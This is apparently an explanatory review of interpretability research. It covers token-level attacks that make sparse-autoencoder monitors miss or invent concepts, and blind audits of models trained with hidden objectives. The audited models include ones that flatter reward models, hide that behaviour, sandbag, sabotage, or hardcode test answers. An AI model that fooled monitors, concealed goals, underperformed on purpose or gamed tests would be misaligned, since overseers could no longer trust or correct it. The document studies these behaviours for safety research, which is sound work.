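Li and colleagues ask whether texts with similar meanings can get very different latents, which could make an SAE miss a concept that is present. They also ask whether texts with unrelated meanings can get similar latents, which could make it report a concept that is absent. Both errors matter for monitoring, where a user may want a harmful request to look harmless.

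To compare two texts, they list the k most active latents for each and calculate

overlap = (latents on both lists) ÷ k

If k is 50 and the lists share 15 latents, the overlap is 30%. The researchers also tested whether changing a token could switch chosen individual latents on or off.

The tester has full access to the model and the SAE, but may only replace one token or add one at the end. For a text of n tokens, Li and colleagues searched for the most damaging change at each position and at the end, then averaged the n + 1 results. A tester who could also choose the position would do more damage than this average.

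### Results for Gemma 2 9B

The main experiment used layer 30 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and an SAE with about 131,000 latents. Li and colleagues paired harmful instructions with unrelated harmless prompts whose overlap was initially below 30%. For comparison, they had another language model write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym.

| Measure | Chosen token | Ordinary synonym |
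|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the original text | 20–30% | 69% |
| Overlap with the unrelated text | nearly doubled | not measured |
| Selected latents switched | over 60% in most settings | none |

The success rate rose to about 90% when the goal was to switch latents off. The search consistently failed only at switching on the latents that were least active on the original text. Li and colleagues think many of these are dead latents, which no input can activate. Results were similar on other datasets and with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

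The synonym results are more worrying in one way, because about 30% of the list changed even though nobody chose the synonyms to change it. But none of the latents selected for that test switched, and these were the most and least active ones. Synonyms therefore seem to affect mainly the weaker latents on the list, which is somewhat reassuring for an investigator who reads only the top few.

A token chosen by the search can affect strong latents too. When the search changed the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" to "Colgate mycelium cut workforce", one latent fell from 4th most active to 1,247th. Li and colleagues also tested latents with clear labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, including one that was active on verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio at a post, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched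 this latent off at "hurled". This is a clear exception to the label, since the verb and its object were still there. But the example is a hand-picked success, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work.

### Whether a small edit is a small change of meaning

Li and colleagues can't measure meaning directly, so they assume that it changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens:

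L₁ × edits ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ × edits

Here L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The assumption can't be strictly true, because a perfect synonym changes one token and no meaning, which breaks the lower limit, and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Li and colleagues defend it as a practical approximation, since small edits typically change meaning only slightly. But instead of making typical edits, they search for the token with the largest effect on the latents, which is more likely than most to change the meaning as well.

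In some of their examples, a large change in SAE features may be an appropriate response to the new word. Changing "sales" to "defenses" in the headline "Federated sales decline in August" raised its overlap with a headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27% to 61%. "Defenses" is a common word on the sports pages, so it may be right for the SAE to represent the new headline as more like sports news. Replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a component of iPhone apps, in "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" reduced the overlap with the original to 24%, but an SAE arguably should register computer code in a business headline. Many of the headlines have only 5 to 10 tokens, so a single token is also a large part of the text.

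Inserting random words would be a useful control. If they reduced the overlap almost as much as the chosen words did, most of the drop would be due to the nonsense rather than the search. The result for "hurled" is harder to dismiss, because a sensible reading of that verb doesn't depend on how many times someone was stabbed.

Tests with natural rewording avoid most of this difficulty. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent, then counts how often the latent is active on them. Some latents that look interpretable often fail to activate on the new texts.

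### Synonyms in five model families

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested SAEs and transcoders for five model families. They picked target words with many dictionary senses in sentences from Wikipedia, which makes the test harder. They then replaced one earlier word with a synonym, replaced all earlier content words, or had a language model rephrase the sentence.

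Their score is the Jaccard index, the number of latents on both top-20 lists divided by the number on at least one. It is lower than Li and colleagues' overlap for the same pair of lists; if the lists share 10 latents, the overlap is 50% but the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the index for the worst layer of each model, with the approximate number of shared latents in brackets.

| Model | Type | One synonym | Full rephrasing |
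|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.27 (9 of 20) | 0.05 (2) |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 (16) | 0.38 (11) |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.62 (15) | 0.33 (10) |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 (13) | 0.20 (7) |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.55 (14) | 0.30 (9) |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 (13) | 0.20 (7) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.54 (14) | 0.33 (10) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 (14) | 0.21 (7) |
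| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.37 (11) | 0.12 (4) |

These numbers also cover activations that don't come from real sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations on the reworded sentences, drew the smallest box that contained them all, and searched the whole box for the point where the top-20 list changed most. If two rewordings give the activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which may not match any sentence. With 768 or more dimensions, nearly all of the box consists of points like this.

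Their opening example has the same weakness. For a request about how someone could "culture" a sample with laboratory equipment, four of the top eight latents had labels related to biology. Ladner and Althoff present the loss of all four as the effect of a synonym, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody". But they found the altered activation by searching the box, so the example doesn't show that rewording the sentence would have this effect. The table is best read as a stress test of the SAEs and transcoders near real activations. The overlap is probably higher for actual synonyms.

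### Guarantees for a whole region

A search can show that a description breaks, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Ladner and Althoff therefore also calculated limits that hold for every point in the box. Suppose a latent has encoder weights w and offset b, and the box has centre c and extends a distance εᵢ on either side of it in dimension i. The latent's value before the ReLU must then lie in the range

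w·c + b ± Σ |wᵢ|εᵢ

For example, with w = (2, −1), b = 0, c = (1, 1) and both distances equal to 0.1, the range is 1 ± 0.3. The whole range is above zero, so this latent is active everywhere in the box. A latent is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value.

The same approach limits how far an SAE can be from the model. For an SAE, the quantity of interest is

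δ = the largest value of |hᵢ − ĥᵢ| in any dimension i, anywhere in the box

where h is the model's activation and ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction. For a transcoder, the comparison is with the MLP's output. Ladner and Althoff's program carries the ranges through the ReLU and the decoder to get a certified upper limit on δ, and a search for bad cases gives a lower limit. In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the growing gap between model and SAE isn't just a product of loose calculations.

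They then retrained the SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2, adding a penalty for the size of the region in which its errors could lie. This reduced the certified limit by about 90%. The average number of latents active on the original sentences also fell from 74 to 14.

The guarantee is still weak. After retraining, the median certified limit was about 50, even though the rewordings of a typical sentence moved no activation more than about 0.7 from the centre of the box. The true errors may be much smaller than 50, but the proof doesn't rule out errors that large. Retraining also seems to make the SAE somewhat less accurate near the original text. When Ladner and Althoff repeated the comparison with a tiny box around each original activation, the median limit was about 30 for the retrained SAE and 11 for the standard one.

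Only 2 or 3 of the top 20 latents were certain to stay on the list. This may be an underestimate, because the calculation compares each latent's lowest value with the highest values of the others, and these may never occur at the same point. The guarantees cover one layer at a time, and a new rewording could fall outside the box. Ladner and Althoff want to link the layers into a proof for the whole model, but their boxes are still too small for this.

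### Whether the SAE or the model is fragile

Li and colleagues argue that their attacks disrupt the SAE while leaving the model's representation mostly intact. Their main evidence comes from linear probes trained on the model's activations to detect a broad concept, such as whether a prompt is harmful or a headline is about business. The altered texts raised the share of cases the probes missed by at most 1.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and at most 4.5 points for any model. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the inserted token.

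This shows that one broad concept remained detectable in each dataset, but the rest of the activation may have changed. The search also targeted the latents, so the probes might do much worse if an attack targeted them instead. A fairer comparison would train the same kind of probe on the SAE's latents. If harmfulness is spread over many latents, that probe might also still detect it, even though the list of top latents had changed.

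An SAE applies a fixed calculation to the model's activations, so its latents can't change unless the activations do. If the activation moves by Δh, the input to a latent with encoder weights w changes by w·Δh. A tiny movement can switch off a weak latent, but switching off a strong one takes a large movement along w, so the activation must have changed substantially in the Colgate example. With ordinary synonyms, a small change in the activation could explain why part of the list changed while the strongest latents stayed on.

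Ladner and Althoff consider it reasonable to attribute the instability that remains after retraining to GPT-2 itself, which changed its most likely next token for 21% of the one-synonym rewordings. But the top token can change because two candidates were almost tied, or because the synonym makes a different continuation more likely. For example, "automobile" is more likely than "car" to come before "industry". A better test would select rewordings for which the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the original and reworded text is close to zero, then check whether the latents still change.

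The clearest evidence against SAEs comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input, by measuring how often a latent that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. In layer 8 of GPT-2, the rate for rare latents fell from 65% to 50% as k rose from 32 to 128, although reconstruction improved. Dictionary size made little difference. Since the model and the paraphrases stayed the same, the SAE's design must be responsible for the drop.

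The latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep a text's active latents above the closest competing latents on a paraphrase. On new texts, the figure for rare latents rose from 47% to 56%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. The same training didn't help on Gemma 2 9B. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, which is not how researchers normally use one.

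Competition for a limited number of places doesn't fully explain the instability, because SAEs without such a limit are unstable too. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and more adjectives switched off more latents. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Most of these now had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative.

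Some latents may disappear for legitimate reasons. The model may have finished using a property of the noun by the layer where its latent disappears, and an SAE reads only one layer at a time. The lost latents also had slightly lower label scores than those that stayed, so some may never have had a simple meaning that an adjective should preserve.

SAEs probably exaggerate changes that start in the model. A missed concept is a problem for a monitor that reads the top latents, whatever the cause. The cause matters for fixing it, because retraining the SAE can remove only the instability that the SAE adds.

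### Interference between features

One proposed reason why small changes can have such large effects is superposition, because features with overlapping directions affect one another's readings. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where aⱼ is the feature's own strength, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers all the other features. Suppose ten other features are active at strength 1, and each has an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with vⱼ. If the signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically change the reading by about 0.3. An attacker can look for an input where they all have the same sign, and the change is then 1.0. This would explain why a chosen word does so much more damage than a synonym.

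The idea goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which found that small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but was cautious about how much this mattered in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changes robustness, and training for robustness changes superposition. They also found the second effect in ResNet18, an image classifier.

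Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to classify inputs after passing the information through a narrow layer. When this layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. When it had two dimensions for eight classes, accuracy under attack was about 11%. The overlaps between the class directions also predicted the direction in which attacks pushed the input, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

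The evidence from larger networks is weaker. In image classifiers with ten classes, widening the last layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. But accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, so most of the vulnerability must have come from elsewhere, possibly from interference in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but don't claim that it is necessary.

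Interference can occur in both the SAE and the model, so it wouldn't settle which is at fault. The Gemma 2 9B SAE has about 131,000 directions for activations of only a few thousand numbers, so its directions must overlap, even if the model can handle overlap among its own features. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference alone can explain how many latents an added adjective switches off, or which ones. They also considered feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, but SAEs designed to reduce absorption behaved much like the others.

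Stevinson and colleagues' work with SAEs is preliminary and covers only an image model. After an SAE rebuilt the activations at one layer, 89–99% of successful attacks on the model still worked, so the SAE had evidently captured much of what the attacks changed. A direct test for language models would use the overlaps between an SAE's directions to predict which latents will switch when a given word changes, then compare those predictions with the latents that do switch.

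## Blind audits of models with planted hidden objectives

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a secret objective, and others investigate the model without knowing the objective and report what they think it is. The first team then compares the report with what it planted. This tests the whole process from tool to conclusion, which is useful because investigators can reach the right conclusion with a flawed tool or the wrong one with a good tool. Researchers call a model with a planted objective a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. The team that trained it knows its objective but usually not the mechanism behind it, so an audit checks the auditors' conclusion but not each step that led to it.

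### A model that tries to please its scorer

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, it first read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor who notices one of these biases, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe, has therefore not yet found the aim behind it.

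Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. The techniques in the study included reading active SAE latents and having the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it may reveal things it has learned to hide as the assistant. With only four teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%, and a team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

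Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, avoided this problem by giving the same audit to AI agents, which can start afresh every time. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this audit to develop the agents, so the rates may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

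Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to the agents' success, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that one of the tools, an SAE, may have worked as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. Agents succeeded when the SAE was trained on the model organism's own training data and failed when it was trained on text that lacked the invented documents. In later experiments by the same researchers, agents with access to only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

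Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, on generic text that didn't include those documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the objective even without access to the training data. The SAE didn't reliably help in any version of the audit. It had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models are biased.

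This is the best result so far for an interpretability tool on this audit, although the researchers had some help that an auditor of a new model would lack. They applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located information about reward-model bias. At a later layer, its explanations mentioned individual biases but not what connected them. The NLA also started as a copy of the model organism, so its weights contained knowledge of the fake paper. A developer could do the same with a real model, but it would then be unclear whether an explanation came from the activation or from the NLA's weights. Researchers could test this by giving the NLA activations from an ordinary Haiku and checking whether its explanations still mention biased reward models.

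### AuditBench

One model organism can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on chats that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it.

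Many of these models confessed when asked directly. The researchers therefore used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another model rewrite the responses to remove them. They trained half the models on the rewritten responses with ordinary supervised training. They trained the other half with a method called KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid, and these models confessed less.

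The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools didn't use the target model's internals. Each used a second language model to write many varied prompts, ran them on the target, and gave the agent the results. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the tool that had the target continue raw text, 53.2% with the one that had it write the user's messages, and 51.6% with the one that supplied the first words of its response.

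The effect of tools that read or changed activations depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table shows the average percentage-point change in success rate for five such tools compared with chat alone.

| How the behaviour was planted | Supervised training against confession | KTO training against confession |
|---|---|---|
| Invented documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | about 0 | −3.8 |

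Interpretability tools would have appeared to help on a benchmark made only from the models in the top left cell. On the models in the bottom right cell, which are probably the hardest to audit, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

SAEs gave little benefit on average but helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific laws came up. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Two of the prompting tools each gave 15 of 16.

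### Evidence that the agent didn't use

A tool can expose the right evidence without helping the auditing agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering a model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often reported misalignment they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

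The agent could also fail to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers for the test cases. SAE latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems gave the agent a useful clue, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

This makes failures in AuditBench hard to interpret, since a more capable agent might have used the same clue well. But tests without an agent can make a tool look too good. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that the oracles beat other interpretability methods on models trained to keep secrets. For each task, the researchers wrote two questions by hand and used the one that did better on validation prompts. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of secret to look for can't tailor the question this way.

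### Innocent models among the suspects

Every AuditBench model has a hidden objective, and the auditor knows this. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. That rate matters because false positives could outnumber correct detections if few models have hidden objectives, as with monitors that look for rare requests.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested auditors on five models. Some deliberately did badly on capability tests, and the others were harmless controls that could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. In the first round, the auditors classified one model correctly and accused every harmless model. In the second, when they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Linear probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models, but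 the planted habits also set off false alarms. The researchers tried SAEs only after they knew which models were which, so the promising signs they found are weak evidence that SAEs would have changed the result.

A later audit at Anthropic went much better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work and included two harmless ones. A researcher who helps run Anthropic's real audits classified all five correctly within two hours. The automated agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The evidence against the other two was in individual transcripts, and the agent lost it when summarising about 2,100 of them.

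The two results probably differ largely because Taylor and colleagues' models were built to defeat the auditors, while the saboteurs had no training in concealment and sometimes stated their intentions outright. The Anthropic audit relied on the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it is not evidence about tools that read activations.

### Why planted behaviours may be easier to find

Training a model on one narrow topic can leave a trace on everything it processes. Researchers can look for this by running the original model and the altered one on unrelated text and calculating

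δ = average of (altered model's activation − original model's activation)

If δ decodes to words such as "cake" and "oven" on text about football, it reveals the planted topic. Minder and colleagues found in earlier work that decoding δ often reveals the topic in this way. An objective that arose gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace, and auditors of a real model may have no suitable earlier version to compare it with.

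In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the ease of exposing a planted quirk depends on the training method. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. The models still differed widely in how easily four interpretability tools could expose the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results.

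A more realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the model's original preference training, often produced models that were harder to interpret, as did distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of one that already has the quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves a trace because its examples are written in an unnatural style, whereas a distilled model learns from another model's ordinary prose. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

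Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find, because crude training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the quirky models and found that the logit lens, which decodes activations into words, worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). They recommend moving a finished model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

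W = (1 − q)W_original + qW_planted

A q of 1 keeps the planted behaviour at full strength, and lower values restore more of the original model. On three new models with biases in medical reasoning, this preserved general abilities better than the usual training did. The paper also criticises earlier studies, including AuditBench, for measuring little beyond how often the planted behaviour occurs. However, AuditBench's appendix does report checks for unintended behaviours and for damage to instruction-following.

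### The same tools on natural behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses to real prompts, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function that generates random numbers. It stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b".

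An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 then read each original conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with agents based on two other companies' models, and further work on the prompts and settings didn't help. All four researchers had helped to develop activation oracles and three had also worked on NLAs, so bias against the tools is unlikely to explain the result.

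Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to find because they appear in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation. If a model is hiding the word "moon", an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. In the random-number example, the cause is in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know that it produced the error. NLA explanations usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but they stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

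Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective, though. The tools could only read activations, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment. The effects of some edits may also be impossible to predict without trying them. The result gives good reason to doubt that success on planted quirks carries over to everyday behaviour. It is weaker evidence about a real hidden objective, which, like a planted quirk, might show up as something unrelated to the conversation.

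Audit designers accept much of the criticism. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative, but point out that planting them lets researchers measure what an auditor missed. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will resemble future systems. Karvonen and colleagues defend their own artificial task on similar grounds. They argue that interpretability is most valuable when nothing else can check the answer, so a tool deserves less trust in those cases if it fails where answers can be checked.

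### Correct conclusions from doubtful labels

An auditor can find the right objective with the help of a wrong label. In the AuditBench case about AI regulation, the agent took a topic from the SAE and then questioned the model until the bias became clear. The questioning would have confirmed the bias even if some of the labels had been inaccurate. The audit of the cheating model failed even though the labels about programming problems were relevant. Researchers could measure what the labels contribute by shuffling them among the latents and seeing how far the success rate falls.

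Labels matter more when auditors can't confirm a finding by other means, as is often the case before a release. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected, but didn't say, that it was being tested. The reports mostly hedge these findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs also revealed reasoning about grading in training transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview that the model had not written out.

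Even where investigators could confirm an explanation, they may not have needed the tool to think of it. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model once ignored a wrong result from a calculator and gave the right answer without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. Karvonen and colleagues examined this and three other published NLA cases, including the one in which the model switched languages, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases therefore no longer look like strong evidence that the NLA was necessary, although the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, and a plausible guess still needs evidence.

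In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built auditing tests for NLAs, including tests of whether an NLA reveals that a hint misled a model or that the model made something up without saying so. Performance improved on every test early in training, but longer training made it worse on some of them. Training an NLA longer to reconstruct activations therefore does not always make it more useful to an auditor.

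## Worst-case ablations and formal guarantees

Researchers ran most of the tests described so far on finished explanations, but they can also build a hard test into the method that produces the explanation. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire did this for a small language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the most damaging ablations while learning how to divide up the network. Other researchers have worked more rigorously on a smaller scale, proving how a circuit or model will behave over a range of conditions.

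### Dividing weights into removable parts

VPD decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent. It measures how far an activation x extends along the direction v, and writes that amount in the direction u:

(uvᵀ)x = (v·x)u

A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the subcomponents can in principle separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition. The subcomponents always add up to the original weights, so VPD, unlike a transcoder, doesn't need a substitute network with a different architecture.

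A separate network then predicts how important each subcomponent is at each token. It reads activations from the whole model and gives every subcomponent a value g between 0 (removable) and 1 (necessary). The remainder Δ always counts as removable. To test the predictions, the method multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, then m is 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0, then m equals r, so the test may delete the subcomponent, halve it or leave it alone. The model's output should stay nearly the same for every combination of r values.

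### Two parts that cancel

The standard circuit test removes everything outside the circuit at once, which can hide a part that matters. Consider again the toy network that should output 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. It answers 1 whenever

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ + h₄ > 0.5

where h₁ is "a OR b", h₂ is "a AND b", and h₃ and h₄ each detect one input without the other. When both inputs are 1, h₁ and h₂ are 1 and the other two are 0. The sum is 0, and the network correctly answers 0. Removing h₁ and h₂ together leaves the sum at 0, so neither seems to matter. But removing h₂ alone raises the sum to 1, and the answer is then wrong.

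Under VPD's rule, h₂ must count as important on this input. So must h₁ if the test compares the sum itself, because removing h₁ alone changes the sum to −1. VPD is this strict because it compares the model's full output probabilities, not just its top answer.

This rule also distinguishes between two circuits that both score perfectly under ordinary ablation. Removing h₂ while keeping h₁ breaks the circuit made up of h₃ and h₄. With h₁ and h₂ as the circuit, the answers stay correct on all four inputs, however much of h₃ and h₄ remains.

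Random ablations can miss such failures. If both inputs are 1 and the test shrinks h₁ and h₂ by random amounts, the answer is wrong only one time in eight. A search for the worst ablation would quickly find the one that keeps h₁ and deletes h₂. In a model with thousands of removable parts, harmful combinations may be far rarer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random ablations alone, a search could still find ablations that made the output worse than random guessing.

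### Training against the worst ablation

VPD minimises a sum of five terms:

loss = ½D(worst) + ½D(random) + β₁(importance) + β₂(frequency) + β₃(remainder)

D is the KL divergence between the original model's output and its output after ablation. The method draws the r values at random for D(random) and adjusts them by gradient ascent to increase the divergence for D(worst). Restarting this search for every batch of text would take too much compute, so training keeps the r values from one batch to the next and improves them by three steps each time.

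The importance term sums gᵖ over all subcomponents, where p is a positive exponent, which pushes the method to mark few of them as necessary. The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs. A subcomponent that is fully important on s tokens adds a penalty of s·log₂(1 + s). One subcomponent needed on eight tokens therefore adds 25.4, while two needed on four tokens each add a total of 18.6. The last term penalises the size of Δ.

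When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same r values on every text in a batch, so that it can't simply exploit the noise in one input. The search then has to find an ablation that does damage across many texts, which would suggest a systematic flaw.

### Combining explanations of single inputs

The long-term aim is to explain single predictions and then combine these explanations into an account of the whole model. Suppose the subcomponents in set S₁ explain the prediction on one text, and those in S₂ explain the prediction on another. If the subcomponents outside each set can be removed in any combination without changing the prediction on its text, then keeping some of them doesn't change it either. Keeping only the subcomponents in S₁ and S₂ should therefore give the right output on both texts.

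Without this requirement, a useless decomposition could look perfect. It could have one component per training text that reproduces the model's output on that text and is marked unimportant everywhere else, plus a final component that makes the total match the real weights. Removing all the unimportant components at once would always give the right output, even though the decomposition is only a lookup table. It would fail a test that kept a few components meant for other texts.

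The same requirement should stop VPD from splitting one mechanism into ever more specialised parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents, it used 6,500 to 7,000 of them each time, whereas transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given.

Their other evidence on splitting is weaker. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest version had more than one close match (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in the largest, compared with 57% for one type of transcoder. But even between VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the best matches averaged about 0.5, so many subcomponents may have had no close match. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions.

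### Results on a small language model

The model under study had four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. VPD used about 10,000 subcomponents and marked an average of 205 per token as having some importance. Keeping only those raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The decomposition withstood a short search for harmful ablations but not a long one.

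| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, ablating supposedly unimportant parts did much more damage than replacing the model with uniform guessing would. The true worst case may be even worse, because gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum.

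Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people would realistically make when studying or editing a model. This standard is sensible for editing but doesn't help much with claims that a dangerous mechanism is absent. The search varies the ablation but not the text, so a mechanism that responds only to a secret phrase would look unimportant on every text without the phrase.

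Harder tests can also make explanations much longer. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that lead the model to predict a closing bracket after "< u , v". When they removed the unimportant parts completely, 14 subcomponents were enough, but these 14 failed under adversarial ablation. For the same prediction two tokens earlier, after "u", adversarial ablation gave an explanation with 162 subcomponents. The short explanation still included parts that matter, since removing two of its subcomponents from the full model reduced the bracket's probability from 54.7% to 4.6%.

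The network that predicts importance is another drawback. Its listed dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Nobody has explained how this network predicts importance, so part of the difficulty of explaining the model now lies in explaining the network.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. With each method's standard training, VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active units. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, whereas transcoders are normally trained on the activations of individual layers. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better. One set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

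But these transcoders did poorly on activations unlike those they had trained on. Those trained on the original model's activations at every layer increased loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. Those trained on activations with errors did badly on clean ones, apparently because they had learned to correct one another's errors. VPD increased loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across all three set-ups. This is probably the best evidence that VPD stays closer to the original computation, even though it isn't always the more accurate replacement.

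### An edit by hand

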